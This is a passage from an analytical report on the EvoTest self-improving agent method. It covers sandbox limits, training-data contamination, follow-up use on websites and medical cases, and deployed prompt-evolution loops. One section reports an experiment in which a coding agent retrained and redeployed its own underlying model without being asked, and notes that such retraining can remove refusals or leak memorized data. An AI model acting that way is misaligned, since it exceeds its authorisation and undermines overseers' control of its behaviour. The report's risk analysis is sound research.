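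The argument is stronger for accidents. A robot that misjudges a movement can injure someone immediately, and resetting the experiment won't undo the injury. In *Zork1*, a player who wanders in the dark may be eaten by a monster called a grue, but the game can be restarted.

The Actor is safe mainly because it has so few ways to act. Software usually harms people through something connected to the outside world, such as a bank account, another computer or a person who believes what it writes. The Actor has none of these, and only the parser responds to its commands. An AI assistant with access to someone's email also has no body, but it could leak private messages or send false instructions to an employer.

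The description fits the Evolver less well, because its function runs on a real computer with a network connection. Even so, the most plausible accidents are minor, such as a frozen program, a lost file or an unexpected bill from a model provider.

### What leaves the sandbox

A sandbox can also restrict information. *Side-channels*, a short online post, argues that fairly simple measures, such as removing access to clocks and networks, can stop a program from learning particular facts about the outside world. This works only if the program's inputs don't reveal those facts either. EvoTest could not meet that condition, because its language models had learned from a vast amount of human writing before the first game. Confinement can limit how the agent uses that knowledge during a run, but can't remove it.

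EvoTest also works only if the sandbox lets information leave the game. The reset after each attempt erases what happened in the story but not what the system learned from it. After the session, the researchers extract the scores, logs and final prompts.

Much of this information is useful only for playing the same game. But someone could apply the more general findings, such as how much the wording of the Evolver's instructions matters, to a task outside any game, on a computer without the original restrictions. Better isolation during the experiment would not have prevented that.

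The Dutch case over Ron Fouchier's bird-flu research depended on the same difference. The dispute was about sending out the paper, so the government did not need to show that the virus had escaped from the laboratory. Confining an experiment protects people from accidents during the run, but publishing the results releases what the researchers learned from the sandbox.

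## Observation after publication: public games, open code and the spread of the method

The EvoTest paper came out in October 2025, so more than a year of later work can show what became of its games, code and method.

The games are the least worrying part because anyone could already download them, and they contain no personal information or anything that would help someone cause harm. They also let other researchers check the results. In the original experiments, EvoTest beat Reflexion on all six games. When Li and colleagues ran EvoTest again for *APEX*, using a newer model and counting only the last five attempts, Reflexion scored higher on *Zork1* (59.8 points to 42.0), *Zork3* (3.0 to 2.4) and *Balances* (20.0 to 18.0). Four people worked on both papers, so this wasn't an independent check. But both methods were only comparisons for a new one, so the team had no obvious reason to favour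 Reflexion.

### Walkthroughs in the training data

Data contamination is a drawback of using public games as tests. Players have published walkthroughs of *Zork* for decades, and a model trained on them may score well by reproducing memorized solutions.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. ChatGPT could offer a walkthrough of *Zork I* in 2023, but using one during play is harder. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the non-learning agent earned about 10 to 14 of the 350 points in *Zork1* (3% to 4%). A model that could recite the walkthrough should have done much better, even in 110 moves. Official hint booklets nearly doubled GPT-5's progress through the Infocom games in TextQuests, so the model can't have remembered most of the solutions.

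Newer models may have memorized more. The table compares the non-learning agent's average score when it runs on two versions of Gemini. The first column is calculated from the AUC figures in the EvoTest paper, and the second comes from *APEX*.

| Game | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Zork1* | about 10 | 39.8 |
| *Zork3* | about 0.4 | 2.8 |
| *Balances* | about 6 | 11.0 |
| *Temple* | about 3 | 6.2 |
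| *Detective* | about 76 | 70.0 |

In relative terms, the newer model improved most on the two *Zork* games, the most famous of the five, and not at all on *Detective*. Better recall would produce this pattern, but better play could too, since the *Zork* scores started so low that a few extra points make a large relative difference.

Contamination could also affect learning. The Evolver ran on o3, which might recognise a game from the transcript and add walkthrough steps that the Actor had never tried. Researchers could look for this in the full logs by marking every instruction that relies on information missing from earlier transcripts, then checking how often these instructions were correct. Frequent success on arbitrary details, such as which of several shelves hides a book, would suggest that o3 was recalling the game from its training data.

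If memory did inflate the scores, EvoTest would be worse at learning unfamiliar tasks than it appears, and the risk from the method would be smaller. New tasks are a better test of whether agents can learn. In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke business workflows into individual rules, spread the rules across practice tasks, and combined them in new ways for the final test. Practice raised the accuracy of self-improving agents by up to 16.44 percentage points. The best agents still scored far below the 91.6% possible with full knowledge of the rules, but it is hard to attribute the gains to remembered answers.

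### Code, instructions and logs

The code and the Evolver's full instructions matter more than the games, because they were not public before and someone can adapt them to another task.

Most of the promised logs would be useful only to people studying the experiment. But the logs would also pair each rewrite with the score that followed, and someone could use those pairs to train a better Evolver. Kim and colleagues trained a model on a similar signal, rewarding each edit to a playbook according to how well a new attempt went with that edit.

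The EvoTest logs would be a small resource for this purpose. The main experiments involved roughly 600 updates, all on the same six games, and anyone with the code can generate more data on a task of their choice. Withholding the logs would therefore make outside checks harder and do little to prevent misuse.

### How ReAct and Reflexion spread

Two earlier methods, ReAct and Reflexion, show how widely developers can use an idea that researchers first tested partly in a text game. Researchers tested both in ALFWorld, a text game released in 2020 about household chores, such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on a desk. Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested ReAct, in which an agent alternates between writing out its reasoning and acting, in October 2022. Noah Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion in March 2023.

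By 2026, ReAct was a standard starting point for practical agents. *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with ReAct-style agents for database queries, competitive programming, software engineering, data science, command-line work and general tool use. LinkedIn's customer support agent follows the same pattern when it decides whether to look something up, according to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also still compare new methods with Reflexion, which Kim and colleagues list among the methods that keep an agent's experience as text.

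ReAct therefore went from the text game ALFWorld to a large company's customer service in less than four years. But the game may have contributed little to that adoption. The ReAct and Reflexion teams also tested their methods on other tasks. Both used factual questions, and the ReAct team added online shopping while the Reflexion team added programming. A developer who wanted a shopping or coding agent could look at those results and ignore ALFWorld. The EvoTest paper reports results only on games, so it gave developers less reason to adopt the method.

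### EvoTest on websites and medical cases

Researchers tested EvoTest outside games within four months. In January 2026, *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* evaluated it on WebArena, a set of realistic working websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map service. Agents had five attempts at each task. On the fifth, they succeeded 42.5% of the time with EvoTest and 36.3% without learning, but an agent that only kept transcripts of its earlier attempts in its prompt reached 43.0%.

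*APEX* found much the same. EvoTest beat the non-learning agent on four of the five kinds of site, including by 18 points on the software platform GitLab, but did worse on maps. Keeping transcripts again worked about as well as EvoTest overall, so someone who wanted a better web agent would have gained little by using EvoTest instead. In the original game experiments, EvoTest had done far better than keeping transcripts, with an average AUC of 0.47 against 0.13. The difference may arise because web tasks, like capture-the-flag exercises, give no partial credit.

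The results in medicine were stronger. *EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as EvoTest, tested agents on 915 patients from published case reports. The agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis, which another model grades from 0 to 100. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average grade was 48.2 with a fixed prompt, 53.6 with EvoPrompt and 57.9 with EvoTest. It was 59.8 with EvoClinician, a new version of the loop that also grades each question and test the agent chose.

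Every case was a new patient, so the higher grades had to come from lessons carried over from earlier cases. This is better evidence of transfer than the original EvoTest experiments provided, because the agent in those experiments replayed one game, although it only shows transfer within medicine. The models may have seen some of the case reports in training, but this is unlikely to explain the differences between methods, because every method used the same models.

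The agent using EvoTest also spent 16% more than the agent with a fixed prompt, mainly by choosing more expensive tests. Removing cost from EvoClinician's grading raised its average cost from 1,275 units to 1,510 but barely changed its grade. This is a mild example of how a self-improving agent can get worse at something its feedback doesn't measure.

He and colleagues are more specific about risk here than in the EvoTest ethics statement. They warn that noisy or biased grading could change the agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, and that people could trust its medical advice too much. They also say that the simulation doesn't show the agent is ready for real patients. But they expect the same approach to work in customer service and financial management, where an agent might propose transactions. The two papers appeared less than four months apart, which makes it hard to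 see such uses as belonging to a distant future.

### Related work by other teams

The web and medical papers each share at least four authors with EvoTest, so they show how its own team and their colleagues used the method. There is less evidence that others have used it. Nie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by He et al., probably EvoTest, but only in a list of earlier work on rewriting agents.

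The TTHE system doesn't need a verifier, which removes one of EvoTest's main limits. It runs several versions of an agent on a batch of tasks, and a language model studies the errors and partial checks, rewrites the code and chooses a version. On a set of database questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 48.7%. Running the original agent ten times and choosing the most common result reached 16.0%, so extra attempts explain little of the gain.

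Nie and colleagues also work out when a rewrite helps if the available checks are unreliable. Suppose the new version changes an answer only when a check flags it. Then

change in accuracy = m[πr − (1 − π)u]

where m is the share of answers that the check flags, π is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, r is the share of those that the rewrite corrects, and u is the share of flagged but correct answers that it spoils.

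With the invented values m = 0.4, r = 0.5 and u = 0.2, accuracy rises by 0.4 × (0.375 − 0.05) = 0.13, or 13 percentage points, if three quarters of the flags are right, and falls by 1 point if only a quarter are. A rough check can therefore replace a verifier if it is right often enough, so such loops can work on more tasks, including harmful ones that don't provide a clear score.

In coding, researchers seem to have built mainly on systems other than EvoTest. *Evo²* (2026) trains the model that rewrites the agent, whereas EvoTest keeps that model fixed. *Evo²* compares its results with those of four earlier self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine but not EvoTest. This suggests EvoTest has had little influence on that line of work, although researchers don't compare their systems with everything that influenced them.

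### Self-improving agents in use

Ren and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that self-improving agents were "moving from research prototypes to deployed systems". LinkedIn's support agent is an example. Its software creates a group of prompts, scores them, keeps the best, and combines and alters those to make the next group. This usually happens every week. The software rejects any prompt that breaks a business rule, however well it scores. LinkedIn runs further checks before gradually releasing a new prompt to customers, and it can return to the previous version if something goes wrong.

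Wang and colleagues compared this system with the company's earlier agent in a two-week randomised test on live customer traffic. The share of questions that customers resolved through self-service rose by 9.0 percentage points, the share of cancellations by 4.8 points, and routing accuracy by 30.6 points. The new system also searched for information differently, so it's unclear how much of these gains came from evolving the prompts. In a separate test with 30 examples, two rounds of evolution raised the best prompt's accuracy from 66.7% to 73.3%, which is only two more correct answers.

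LinkedIn's loop is more tightly controlled than EvoTest's, whose new configurations go straight into the next attempt. Wang and colleagues also chose not to let the agent accumulate memories freely, so it can keep a lesson long term only as a saved version that has passed evaluation. These precautions make sense for an agent that talks to customers, but someone who copied the loop could leave them out.

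People can also run such agents themselves. *Agents of Chaos* describes OpenClaw as an open-source framework that connects language models to lasting memory, tools, scheduling and messaging. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites OpenClaw as evidence that self-evolving agents are "no longer hypothetical". The paper adds that current examples are closer to personal assistants than to services a large company could use across its teams.

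*From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* (2026) describes a self-improving agent built on OpenClaw. A separate program called Evolver turns the agent's past failures into short instructions for later tasks. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, this raised the scores of two Gemini models by about 9.5 percentage points each, with the better one reaching 27.14%. Lasting memory and a public add-on are therefore enough to build a loop that improves an agent on difficult work.

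An agent can also change itself when nobody has set up a loop. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described an experiment in which a coding agent had to fix an application that was giving users wrong answers. The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language called kelp and ran on the same open model as the agent. The agent traced the errors to the model, retrained it and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and future copies of the agent, although nobody had asked it to train or replace a model.

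Irregular also showed that this kind of retraining could make a model memorize sensitive information and reproduce it later, or stop refusing requests it had learned to refuse. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. They were better at proposing retraining than at completing it. The experiment shows that an agent's weights stay fixed only if the agent has no means of changing them, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in an ordinary company, because the researchers gave the agent everything it needed to retrain.

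### AI research done by AI

The leading companies have already begun the long-term development the EvoTest team had in mind. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do. Researchers outside these companies are working on it too. The survey by Liu and colleagues treats autonomous AI research as one of four main applications of self-improving agents, alongside software engineering, scientific discovery and web agents.

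Automated AI research therefore doesn't seem remote. But the companies' figures measure code and working time, so they don't show that each gain is helping to produce the next, as recursive self-improvement requires. They also don't show how much improvement loops contributed, since a company could get similar results by giving a better model the same tools.

### Why the spread is hard to trace to one paper

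This record may suggest that the path from a game to practical use is short. EvoTest went from text adventures to simulated patients in less than four months, and its developers already had financial work in mind. The record may also suggest that self-improving agents are now so common that one more paper about games adds little. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists at least 494 references.

Both readings can be true, because the first concerns how quickly people find uses for this kind of method and the second how much EvoTest added. The second reading has more support for EvoTest itself. The method did no better on the web than keeping old transcripts, and its known uses outside games come from its own team and their colleagues. The LinkedIn researchers name EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, both older than EvoTest, among the methods that motivated their work. The main evidence against the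 second reading is the medical experiment, in which EvoTest beat EvoPrompt by 4.3 points.

Citations don't reliably show how much influence a paper had, because researchers often cite a paper only to acknowledge that it exists, and engineers may use an idea in a product without citing anyone. Timing is also unreliable, because the great improvement in language models between 2022 and 2026 could have made both EvoTest and LinkedIn's system practical without either influencing the other. LinkedIn's engineers may also have started work before the EvoTest paper appeared.

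Copied material would be better evidence. The Evolver's instructions are long and specific, so someone could search public code for passages taken from them, or for projects that reuse parts of the EvoTest software. Interviews with the developers could then show what they would have used instead and how much time EvoTest saved them, such as the week it might have taken to write a similar loop.

Even a thorough search would miss private use. A company may adapt the code for an internal tool and never mention it, and a criminal who used it to practise break-ins would have good reason to hide that. Finding no harmful use would therefore be only weak evidence that there had been none.
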